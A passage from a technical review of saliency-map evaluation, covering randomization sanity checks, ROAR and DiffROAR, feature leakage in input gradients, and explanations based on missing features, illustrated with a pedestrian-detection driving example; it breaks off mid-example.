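The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed, since their maps changed with the weights. Guided Backpropagation failed. It works like the input gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU in the backward calculation. Its maps stayed almost the same in every network, even when all the weights were random. So did the maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. In one example, an Inception v4 network estimated a child's age from an X-ray of the skeleton. The Guided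 Backpropagation map for the trained network was almost identical to the map for a network with random weights.

Maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input still showed the shape of a bird after several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights. Their rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when computed on absolute values, but with signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

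This happens because both methods multiply by the pixel values. Suppose a fraction *p* of the pixels in a picture of a digit are equally bright and the rest are black. Multiply the picture by two unrelated sets of random gradients. The black pixels score zero in both maps, and the expected rank correlation between the unsigned maps is

$$\frac{3(1-p)}{3(1-p)+p^2}$$

If a fifth of the pixels are bright, the expected correlation without signs is 0.98, even though the two maps share only the picture. With signs, it is zero. Whether Integrated Gradients passes therefore depends on whether the comparison includes signs, and many published heatmaps omit them.

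### Shuffling the labels

The second test randomizes the training labels instead of the model's weights. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST training images, so that a picture of a 0 might be labeled 7, and trained the same architectures on them to more than 95% training accuracy. A network can reach that accuracy only by memorizing individual pictures, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. The researchers then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

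The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The Guided Backpropagation maps also changed but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. In the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, many scores changed sign, but the shape of the digit remained. An analyst could easily mistake such a map for a sensible explanation, although the network cannot recognize digits.

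### Why edges are false reassurance

Adebayo and colleagues compared the saliency maps for three photographs with the output of an edge detector. The maps most similar to that output, both by eye and by SSIM, came from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, the same methods that failed the randomization tests.

A small calculation in the paper shows how a convolutional network can produce edges without any learning. Take a network that slides one 3-by-3 filter *w* over a grey image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. Let *a* be 1 at positions where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. The gradient at pixel (*i*, *j*) is then

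$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl}$$

Within a uniform region such as a road surface, the pattern of active positions is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is also the same. At the border of a coat, the pattern changes and so does the gradient. This holds for any filter, including a random one.

A method that mostly traces edges will therefore outline a pedestrian in front of a plain wall and leave a pedestrian in dark clothing at night unmarked, whether or not the network uses them. Someone looking for omissions would not notice if the network ignored the first pedestrian, and might wrongly suspect it of ignoring the second.

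When applied to photographs, LIME and SHAP often score superpixels, which are patches that a separate algorithm cuts along visible borders. The resulting maps follow the contours of objects for any model, and only the brightness of each patch depends on the model.

A saliency map can also highlight the region a human would choose without depending much on what the model has learned. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, found that SmoothGrad pointed to the diseased part of the leaf more often than Grad-CAM did. But after the researchers randomized the classifier and the last block of layers, the SmoothGrad maps still had a correlation of 0.81 with the originals, compared with 0.37 for Grad-CAM. The paper concludes that much of the SmoothGrad map comes from the structure of the image and warns readers to interpret the pointing score accordingly.

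A map that looks like a line drawing can still depend on the network, so finding out whether it does requires running the test. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a masking method whose maps resemble edge detection. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the maps produced before and after randomizing every weight had a correlation of 0.28, and their highlighted areas hardly overlapped.

### The choice of task

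Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the 2018 results depend on the images as much as on the methods. Because an MNIST image contains nothing but one digit, the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and the map for a random network may well do the same. ImageNet photographs also tend to show one centred object. Even a good method would therefore be expected to produce similar maps for trained and random networks.

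In causal terms, the task is a confounder, since it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use to compare the maps. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should look at something different from what a random one responds to:

- In the first, they deleted the bottom half of about half the MNIST digits and trained a network to tell damaged digits from whole ones.
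- In the second, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy.
- In the third, they placed two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The network reached an accuracy of about 77%.

In the example maps from these tasks, Guided Backpropagation clearly distinguished the trained networks from the random ones, and the plain gradient did too on the second and third tasks. For the espresso and the baboon, both methods gave positive scores only to the espresso when the network had learned the task, and to both photographs when it had not. Yona and Greenfeld see no reason, on this evidence, to prefer either method. They suspect that the test is "too weak" to separate existing methods.

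The evidence consists of example pictures judged by eye, the kind of judgement the 2018 paper warned about. It does refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation is insensitive to the network in general, but on ordinary photographs a user still could not use the method to tell a trained network from a random one. A street scene contains many objects, so it is probably more like the paired photographs than like a single centred bird. The problem may therefore be less severe for driving than the 2018 failures suggest, but confirming this would require running the test on driving images.

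### Noise and intact layers

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a different reason for doubt when they compared the randomization test with a deletion test that blurs patches of a photograph instead of removing pixels. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on the deletion test, but much worse on the randomization test. LRP passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among each neuron's inputs according to their contributions.

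Part of the explanation is that the similarity measures reward noise. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where σ_AB is the covariance between patches of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and *C_2* is a small constant. If one map is random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are known to resemble noise. A method can therefore do well because its maps follow the weights or because they are erratic, and the score doesn't show which.

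The other part concerns the order of randomization, which is directly relevant to omissions. Randomizing the upper layers leaves the lower ones working as trained. The network can be written as *g*(φ(*x*)), where φ is the lower layers and *g* the upper ones. If φ does not respond to a feature, no choice of *g* can make the output depend on it. In an experiment with the classifier VGG-16, the surface of a lake and the grass of a golf course scored low both before and after the randomization.

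Suppose the lower layers of a driving network fail to register pedestrians at night. A correct saliency map is dark over a pedestrian, and it must stay dark until the randomization reaches those layers. The test penalizes the method for this stability, so a method that scatters noise over the pedestrian scores better even though its map is worse.

Strong activations also tend to survive randomization. Binder and colleagues consider a single neuron with random weights and two equal-sized groups of activations, where every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as every activation in the other. They prove that the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one. In networks with skip connections, which carry activity past a layer unchanged, randomizing that layer may barely change the output, in which case a faithful map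 should barely change either.

Binder and colleagues accept that changing the model should change the map, but conclude that the test can only show whether a method passes or fails and should not be used to rank the methods that pass. A pass/fail test still needs a cut-off, and *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) proposes one based on how similar two images look to people at a given SSIM.

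### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Smooth MPRT ("model parameter randomisation test") averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, which removes much of the noise, and it randomizes from the first layer upwards. Gradient-based methods did worse under this version, and the gap between the best and worst methods shrank from 0.38 to 0.34 in SSIM for VGG-16.

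Efficient MPRT does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each map into bins, computes the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, and asks how much the entropy rises when all the weights are random:

$$\frac{\xi(\text{random})-\xi(\text{trained})}{\xi(\text{trained})}$$

On this measure, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient, the reverse of the 2018 order. All ten methods changed somewhat and so passed the yes-or-no test, but Hedström and colleagues judge that all of them did poorly in absolute terms. In some settings, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP ranked below random scores. A further weakness here is that a histogram contains no locations, so moving the bright region from the pedestrian to a billboard would not change the result.

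The revisions have not ended the dispute. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) applied the original test and both revisions to Grad-CAM, one of the methods that passed most clearly in 2018. On three architectures, the tests gave values that were zero or very small regardless of the network's accuracy, and the paper concludes that these tests do not suit Grad-CAM.

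*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the calculations behind the maps rather than the maps themselves. It treats a method's backward pass as a probability distribution over routes through the network, and measures the distance between the distributions for the trained and randomized networks. On a vision transformer with fully random weights, the maps from one version of LRP kept a rank correlation of 0.45 with the trained network's maps, while the distance between the calculations was as large as between unrelated random networks. The calculation contained information about the weights that was lost when the method reduced it to a map. This finding is useful to someone designing a better method, but it doesn't help a safety engineer who looks at the map.

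Another common check, used in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), is to shuffle the image's pixels and see whether the map changes, but an edge detector would easily pass it.

### Object detectors

The networks discussed so far all classify whole images, but a car needs a detector, which draws a box around each object and labels it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied both tests to detectors. For the weights test, they used three detectors trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs: Faster R-CNN, SSD512 and the more recent EfficientDet-D0. The saliency methods were Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad's averaging. They made separate maps for a detection's label and for the coordinates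 of its box.

They measured SSIM and also scored the maps by eye on six criteria, such as whether the map from the randomized detector looked like edge detection, showed artifacts or had a different texture. The scores, based on 15 images, were as follows:

| Detector | Guided Backpropagation, with and without SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients, with and without SmoothGrad | Main problem after randomization |
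|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 | None noted |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 | Maps resemble edge detection |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 | Checkerboard patterns with Guided Backpropagation |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the saliency method. However, EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so Guided Backpropagation has no step at which to discard negative values and reduces to the plain gradient, which passed in 2018. Its perfect score on that detector is therefore a result for the plain gradient, which weakens their conclusion.

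The paper is also inconsistent about what counts as passing. According to its results section, all the methods pass the weights test because the maps changed, but its figure captions say that Faster R-CNN fails, and its conclusion says that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests. The problem is again the lack of a cut-off. The ranking of detectors is tentative because it is based on 15 images scored by eye.

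For the labels test, they trained one version of SSD to find debris in sonar images and another on random labels and distorted boxes. No method failed, but for some objects the maps differed only in texture and in the size of the scores. The largest score for one object was about 6 × 10⁻⁴ with the true labels and 10⁻¹⁷ with the random ones. Software that rescales every map from 0 to 1 before displaying it hides that difference, unless the user reads the numbers beside the colour bar.

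Later papers ran similar tests on object detectors and driving networks. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) randomized the weights of the detector DETR and reports that, over 100 detections, its own method's maps depended on them. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) randomized a steering network and found that the rank correlation with the original maps fell only to 0.56 when every weight was random, so a steering map can look roughly right even if the network has never learned to steer. The paper attributes the remaining correlation to the geometry of the input.

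### What passing leaves open

A method whose maps stay the same when all the weights are random cannot reveal an omission, so a useful method must pass at least that version of the test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* adds that a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative for the task.

The search for omissions is such a task. The input gradient passed both tests in 2018, but in the example of the pedestrian and the dashboard light, it could not distinguish a network that would stop for a pedestrian from one that never would.

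A randomized network is also a poor substitute for a network with an omission. Its output usually depends on the pedestrian's pixels as arbitrarily as on all the others, so the correct map for it is not dark over the pedestrian. A network with an omission may otherwise drive well. To test whether a saliency method can detect an omission, one would train two networks that differ mainly in whether their output depends on pedestrians, and check whether their maps differ over the pedestrians.

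None of the randomization tests examines a model known to ignore something it should attend to. Yona and Greenfeld's networks for digits and added shapes come closest, because the task determines what each network has to use. But each network is right to ignore the other object, and Yona and Greenfeld looked at a handful of maps. Experiments with planted spurious cues, and with BlockMNIST, a dataset whose images contain a block that carries no information about the label, also start from a known answer.

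## Why input gradients can point to the wrong region

The input gradient did well in the original randomization tests, so its maps do depend on what a network has learned. That doesn't show that the brightest pixels in a map matter most to the prediction, though people who read gradient maps usually assume they do. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested this assumption, which they stated as the claim that pixels with larger gradients, ignoring the sign, are more relevant to the model's prediction than pixels with smaller ones.

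### Removing pixels and retraining

A deletion test does not settle the matter, because a photograph with deleted pixels is unlike anything in the training data, and the network may fail for that reason rather than because it lacks the deleted information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there.

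Hooker and colleagues' benchmark, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), therefore trains a new network each time it removes pixels. It computes a saliency map for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and trains a network of the same design from scratch on the altered images. The further the new network's test accuracy falls, the better the maps located the useful pixels. They ran the benchmark on ImageNet and on datasets of birds and food, training five networks for each setting.

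Removing the pixels that the gradient, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation ranked highest reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels. This is partly because pixels with large negative scores were ranked low. Squaring the scores changes the ranking only by moving those pixels to the top, and all three methods then did slightly better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients from noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients.

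ROAR has its own weaknesses. When features are redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) found that the benchmark also rewards blurry maps. The researchers erased half of each picture in a bird dataset without using a saliency map. The retrained network had 71% accuracy when they erased scattered pixels and 28% when they erased one random rectangle. Blurring a saliency map cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, so the shape of the erased area may explain some of these two methods' lead on ROAR.

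### DiffROAR

ROAR looks only at the top of the ranking, whereas the assumption that Shah and colleagues wanted to test compares the top with the bottom. Their version, DiffROAR, keeps only the top-ranked *k*% of the pixels in each image, sets the rest to zero and trains a new network. It then does the same with the bottom-ranked *k*% and subtracts one test accuracy from the other:

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k)=\mathrm{Acc}(\text{top }k\%)-\mathrm{Acc}(\text{bottom }k\%)$$

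A random ranking has an average DiffROAR of 0. If a network reaches 60% accuracy from the top-ranked tenth of the pixels and 65% from the bottom tenth, DiffROAR is −5 points, which means the ranking placed the less useful pixels above the more useful ones.

Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's logit and averaged each result over five runs. They compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training slightly alters every training image to increase the network's error as much as possible, then trains the network to classify the altered image correctly.

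| Dataset | Network | DiffROAR, ordinary training | DiffROAR, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Fully connected, two hidden layers | Positive | Positive, and roughly 10 to 30 points higher at *k* = 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected, two hidden layers | About the same as a random ranking | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative for *k* below about 40% | Positive |
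| ImageNet-10 (80,000 photographs in ten broad classes) | ResNet-18 | Negative for *k* below about 40% | Positive |

On the two photograph datasets, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest. At *k* = 20%, three other convolutional designs scored about −5, 2 and 1 points after ordinary training, and about 15 after adversarial training.

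DiffROAR measures which pixels help a new network. This is evidence about the original network only if both networks learn to use the same features, which Shah and colleagues acknowledge as the method's main limitation. DiffROAR's results may also depend on the shape of the masks, as ROAR's do. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which they knew which region the gradients should highlight.

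### BlockMNIST

Each BlockMNIST image consists of two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label. The other, called the null block, always contains a square with diagonal lines through it, so it gives no information about the label. The order of the blocks is random.

Networks trained on these images reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the null block left their predictions unchanged on almost every image. A map of what the network used should therefore be bright over the digit and dark over the null block. But the gradients highlighted both blocks, in a fully connected network and in a ResNet-18. The same happened with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits.

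Shah and colleagues attribute this to what they call feature leakage, in which the gradient for one image also highlights the places where useful features appear in other images. To check, they made a version of the dataset in which the digit is always on top. The gradients of networks trained on that version highlighted only the digit. The null block looked the same as before, so its lines alone could not have caused the earlier highlighting.

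The gradient correctly measures sensitivity here. Other training images have a digit where this one has the null block, so drawing parts of a digit there could well change the logit. The map shows where a change would affect the output, but its reader usually wants to know what the network relied on in this image. *Null importance* (2026), which compared five attribution methods on MNIST digits, also traces some of their disagreement to different definitions of an irrelevant pixel.

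Integrated Gradients, LRP, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion also highlighted the null block in ordinary networks, and LRP sometimes highlighted only that block in ResNet-18. Blacking out the whole block rarely changed the prediction, but that check recorded only the predicted label. An occlusion map can register changes in score that are too small to change the label, which may explain why occlusion highlighted the block.

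### Why gradients leak

A small example shows the mechanism. Let each input be a list of ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, is +1 or −1, and its sign is the label. The other nine numbers are 0. The following function classifies every such input correctly by its sign:

$$f(x)=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5$$

If the signal is in position 2, the gradient there is 1, but it is also 1 in positions 1, 3, 4 and 5. The gradient correctly rules out the last five positions, where a signal never appears, but it cannot show which of the first five holds the signal in a given input.

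Shah and colleagues prove a more general result, with blocks of numbers in place of single numbers and a little noise in every block. Their network is infinitely wide and has one hidden layer of ReLU units. Chizat and Bach had shown that if training such a network converges, it converges to a max-margin classifier, which separates the two classes by the widest possible gap for weights of a given size. Shah and colleagues prove that there is a max-margin classifier whose gradient has the same nonzero size in every block where the signal can appear and is zero in every other block. For the lists of ten numbers, this classifier behaves like a multiple of the sum above.

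The theorem does not guarantee that training will find this classifier. But in an experiment with the ten-number inputs, ordinary networks with 10,000 hidden units gave equal weight to all five positions while classifying every test input correctly.

Gradient times input would solve the ten-number problem because it multiplies the gradient by 0 in the empty positions. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros would also solve it. Both methods fail on BlockMNIST because the null block contains visible lines. Street scenes are similar, since a place with no pedestrian contains road surface, not zeros.

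### What a highlighted pedestrian proves

Suppose a driving network brakes for cars but ignores pedestrians, and cars appeared almost anywhere on the road ahead in its training data. When a pedestrian stands in the road, the gradient at those pixels may be large, because making them look more like a car would raise the brake logit. The saliency map would then highlight a pedestrian the network ignores. This example extends a result about digits to driving, which Shah and colleagues did not test, but nothing in the mechanism is specific to digits.

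So a map that covers the pedestrian is weak evidence that the network used the pedestrian. It helps to compute a second map for the same stretch of road with nobody on it. If the second map is just as bright where the pedestrian had been, the brightness in the first map had little to do with the pedestrian. This comparison exposes the problem in the ten-number example, because the gradient there is the same wherever the signal is.

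*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) proposes a test that controls which parts of an image can influence the output, so that any score elsewhere must be wrong. The test is useful, but it would not catch feature leakage. Leakage affects places that matter in other images, while the test only detects scores in places that cannot influence the output. The plain gradient is exactly zero in those places, so it would pass.

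### The same decisions with different gradients

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise a separate objection to gradients of logits. Take any function *g* of the image and add it to every logit. The softmax then gives

$$\frac{e^{f_i(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+g(x)}}=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

because the factor *e^g(x)* cancels. The new network assigns the same probabilities as the old one to every image. But the gradient of each logit has changed from ∇*f_i* to ∇*f_i* + ∇*g*, and *g* can be anything.

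Adding the same function of the input to every logit can hide a feature that the network uses. Let *x* be 1 if a pedestrian is present and 0 if not, and suppose that the logit for "brake" is 2*x* and the logit for "keep going" is 0. Subtracting 2*x* from both gives 0 for "brake" and −2*x* for "keep going". The car drives as before, but the gradient map for "brake" is now blank over the pedestrian, whose influence appears only in the map for "keep going". A shift can also highlight a feature that the network ignores. If a network ignores pedestrians, adding 2*x* to both logits makes the pedestrian bright in the map for "brake" without changing how the car drives.

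The objection applies to any method that scores a single logit, which can include Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. Gradients of the probabilities escape it, and so do gradients of the difference between two logits, because *g* cancels in the subtraction. Gradients of the training loss also escape. For the usual cross-entropy loss they are

$$\nabla \ell_i=-\nabla f_i+\sum_j p_j\nabla f_j$$

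and since the probabilities *p_j* add up to 1, the two contributions of ∇*g* cancel. For a network that chooses between braking and keeping going, the difference between those two logits is the natural quantity to explain. A network that outputs a steering angle directly has no softmax, so the problem does not arise.

Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for interpretation, but they do not consider loss gradients safe either. Adding a tiny, rapid ripple ε sin(*mx*) to the loss changes the loss by at most ε but can change its gradient by as much as *m*ε, which is large if the ripple is fast enough. When a network is very confident, its loss gradient is close to zero, so noise can easily dominate it. Loss gradients also do not prevent leakage. Shah and colleagues' theorem is about loss gradients, which gave negative DiffROAR scores for *k* below 30% in their experiments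 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10.

The argument shows that a misleading *g* is possible. Ordinary training doesn't favor such a *g*, but the loss is the same for every *g*, so minimizing it doesn't rule one out either. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why gradient maps look sensible at all, given this freedom. They suggest that a logit also roughly measures how typical an image is of its class, in which case its gradient shows what would make the image more typical. When they trained networks to make this implicit model of the images better or worse, gradient quality rose or fell with it. On this account, a map can outline an object because the object is typical of the class, even if the decision hardly depends on it.

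### Training networks to have better gradients

Adversarial training is the most promising remedy so far. On BlockMNIST, the gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. The maps from the five other methods did too, except LRP on ResNet-18. On all four datasets in the table, DiffROAR rose as Shah and colleagues allowed larger alterations during training.

The ten-number example suggests why adversarial training works. Suppose an adversary can change each number by up to 0.35. Lowering each of the first five by 0.35 takes their sum from 1 to −0.75, so the simple sum gives the wrong answer. A more robust rule counts only large values. Shah and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training leads to a rule in which a position has no effect unless its absolute value exceeds 1/3. The gradient would then be zero at every empty position and highlight only the signal.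 In a network they trained against changes of up to 0.35, the gradient did highlight only the signal, but they could not prove the conjecture.

Because of the same threshold, a dark region does not necessarily mean that the model ignores that region. Under the robust rule, an empty position has a gradient of zero, even though placing a signal there would change the answer.

The adversarially trained networks in Shah and colleagues' experiments were less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks, and each training step took an extra eight-step search for the most harmful alteration. Two other kinds of training that improve gradients also lowered accuracy in Srinivas and Fleuret's experiments. Their ordinary ResNet-18 classified 78.01% of CIFAR-100 images correctly. Penalizing large gradients reduced this to 76.60%, and score matching, which trains the network's implicit model of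 the images directly, reduced it to 72.20%, although other settings did better.

More fundamentally, all these remedies produce a different network, and its gradients cannot show whether the network already in a manufacturer's cars ignores pedestrians. The manufacturer would have to install the new network, and some of the lost accuracy might be in detecting pedestrians.

Srinivas and Fleuret report that gradients from their specially trained networks identified an ordinary network's least important pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. They count this in favour of their training method. But a map computed from another network contains no information about a fault that only the ordinary network has, so a map can do well on this test and still be useless for finding what a model wrongly ignores.

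*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) edits a trained network instead of retraining it from scratch. On BlockMNIST, an edit based on a single cleaned image greatly reduced leakage in Integrated Gradients maps, and accuracy stayed the same or rose. Editing takes much less computation than adversarial training, but both methods produce a network different from the original.

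### Gradients in transformers

Shah and colleagues tested only fully connected and convolutional networks, but many recent vision systems use transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from them using a mechanism called attention. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 saliency methods on eight networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs with exact outlines of the objects. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, 44% of the plain gradient map's total score fell inside the object. The figure was 30% for ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, and between 28% and 32% for three other transformers. A hybrid of convolution and attention reached 46%. A uniformly random map would score 18%.

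This suggests that gradient maps are less concentrated on the object in many transformers. The networks also differ in size, so their design may not be the only cause. More importantly for finding what a model ignores, the score measures how much the map overlaps with the object, not with what the network used, so a correct map should score badly if the network relies on the background.

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, identify a reason why transformer gradients are hard to read. A layer of a transformer multiplies its input by weights that themselves depend on the input. Leaving out the constant term, one can write this for a single number as *F(x)* = *L(x)·x*, and the product rule then gives

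$$F'(x)=L(x)+L'(x)\,x$$

The first term is the weight that the layer applied. The second describes how that weight would change with the input, and it can be large and unstable. DAVE drops the second term and averages the first over slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image. On ViT-B/16, 79% of DAVE's map fell inside the box around the object, compared with 55% for gradient times input.

Dropping that term makes the maps cleaner, but it can also hide a real influence. For example, the output might be *a(x_1)·x_2*, where *x_1* describes the pedestrian and *x_2* describes the lane ahead. The pedestrian affects the output only by changing *a*, the weight given to the lane. A method that holds *a* fixed therefore gives the pedestrian a score of zero, even if the car would have kept going had the pedestrian not been there.

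## Features whose absence the model uses as evidence

A saliency map has nowhere to put a score for something that is not in the input. Suppose that a driving network's logit for "keep going" is

$$S = 3r - 5p$$

where *r* is 1 if there is open road ahead and *p* is 1 if there is a pedestrian on it. On an empty road the logit is 3, and a pedestrian would lower it to −2, so the car keeps going partly because nobody is there. But if *r* and *p* are both 0 for a black baseline image, Integrated Gradients credits all 3 points to the pixels that show the road. It would produce the same map for *S* = 3*r*, a network that ignores pedestrians.

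The difficulty is specific to inputs like images. In a table with a "pedestrian present" column, a 0 can receive a score. If half of the frames contain a pedestrian, Shapley values that fill in unknown features independently give that 0 a score of +2.5. An image has no such column. The input gradient can be large where a feature might appear, as it was at the null block in BlockMNIST, but the score applies to the pixels there now, and the map doesn't show what is missing.

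### Pertinent negatives

Doctors often reason from what a patient does not have. Someone with a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills probably has flu rather than pneumonia. The missing sputum and chills are called pertinent negatives, and Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, look for their equivalent in neural networks. Their method searches for a small addition δ to the input *x* that changes the predicted class *t*, by minimizing

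$$c\cdot\max\Big\{S_t(x+\delta)-\max_{i\neq t}S_i(x+\delta),\,-\kappa\Big\}+\beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1+\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+\gamma\lVert x+\delta-\mathrm{AE}(x+\delta)\rVert_2^2$$

The first term falls until another class's score exceeds the original class's score by κ. The next two terms keep the addition small and limit it to a few pixels. AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress ordinary images and rebuild them. It rebuilds unusual images poorly, so the last term penalizes unrealistic additions.

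For one handwritten 3, the search found that adding a short horizontal line at the top would turn the digit into a 5. According to this explanation, the network classifies the digit as a 3 partly because that line is missing. A negative score on an ordinary saliency map instead marks something present in the image that counts against the class.

Dhurandhar and colleagues also tried the method on a company's invoices, which a network had sorted by risk of fraud. In a sample of 45 invoices, experts found about 95% of the pertinent negatives acceptable. Adding the pertinent negatives changed the predicted class every time, but this is weak evidence because the search only keeps additions that change the class.

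*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual explanation, a small change to the input that would have led to a different output. The result therefore depends on which change is smallest. For the network that brakes when it sees the dashboard light, the smallest addition that makes it brake is that light, so the search would stop there without considering pedestrians.

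### Why black does not mean absent

On handwritten digits, "adding" something means making black pixels lighter. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest that the most common pixel value could replace black as the baseline in colour images. Largely the same group explain why this fails in a follow-up, *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (Luss, Chen and colleagues, 2019). The background can be any colour, and if an object is darker than its background, raising the object's pixel values makes it disappear, yet the method would count this as an addition.

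One method defines adding a feature as raising the score of an attribute. For photographs of faces, it uses classifiers trained on attributes such as hair colour, and it penalises the search for lowering an attribute's score. A generative model keeps the result realistic. This works for colour photographs, but the search can only add attributes that somebody has labelled or that the generative model has learned to vary.

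Black pixels also influence the network's predictions. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares of ImageNet photographs, and a ResNet-50's predictions drifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. With a quarter of the picture black, the predictions mostly had little to do with what was still visible. With a vision transformer, they could delete patches from the input instead of painting over them, and its predictions stayed related to the original class. Even deleting patches isn't quite the right comparison for a driving network, because it leaves a hole in the picture instead of showing an empty road.

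Other fillings have similar problems. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested noise, single colours, shuffled pixels and several other replacements. None both removed the information and kept the image close to the network's training data. The network usually classified even images made up entirely of filling with confidence.

### Encoded absence

Hesse and colleagues avoid the question of what absence looks like by asking what happens when the feature is present. Let *z* be the activation of a neuron, which can also be one of the network's outputs, and let *C* be 1 if the feature is in the image and 0 if not, with everything else unchanged. The neuron encodes the absence of the feature, in the context of image *x*, if

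$$z(x, C=1) < z(x, C=0)$$

A construction proves that networks can use a feature's absence as evidence. A neuron that responds to the absence of feature *b* needs a negative weight from an earlier neuron that detects *b*, and a source of positive input. Without the positive input, its output would be ReLU(−3*b*), which is 0 whether or not *b* is present. With another feature *a* as the positive source, ReLU(2*a* − 3*b*) is 2 when *a* appears alone and 0 when *b* appears with it. The positive input can also come from an average over the previous layer or from a constant bias.

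Hesse and colleagues take their biological example from a model of motion vision in fruit flies, in which a cell responds to rightward motion and is inhibited by leftward motion. An approaching predator produces motion in several directions at once, so the cell can distinguish its approach from simple rightward motion.

They propose two ways to find encoded absences, both using existing tools. The first, non-target attribution, computes the map for an output on images that belong to other classes. For "keep going", these would be frames where the right action was to brake. In a frame with a pedestrian, the network with *S* = 3*r* − 5*p* gives the road a score of 3 and the pedestrian −5, while the network that ignores pedestrians gives the pedestrian 0. The maps for the empty road could not distinguish these two networks.

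The other tool is feature visualization, which normally searches for the image or patch that activates a neuron most. If the neuron encodes the absence of a feature, that image leaves the feature out. Hesse and colleagues therefore search for the input that gives the lowest activation, measured before the ReLU. This method does not require guessing the feature in advance.

### The green-pixel network

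One example is a small network trained to tell whether an image contains a green pixel. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels and mostly black, with 8 to 12 pixels in shades of red, blue or a mixture of the two. Half of the images also contain one green pixel. The network has one output for "green" and one for "no green". It passes each pixel separately through two small layers and averages the results over the image.

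The following weights are made up, but they have the same structure as the ones the network learned. Leave out the division by the number of pixels, and let *R* be the sum of all red and blue values in the image and *G* the sum of the green values:
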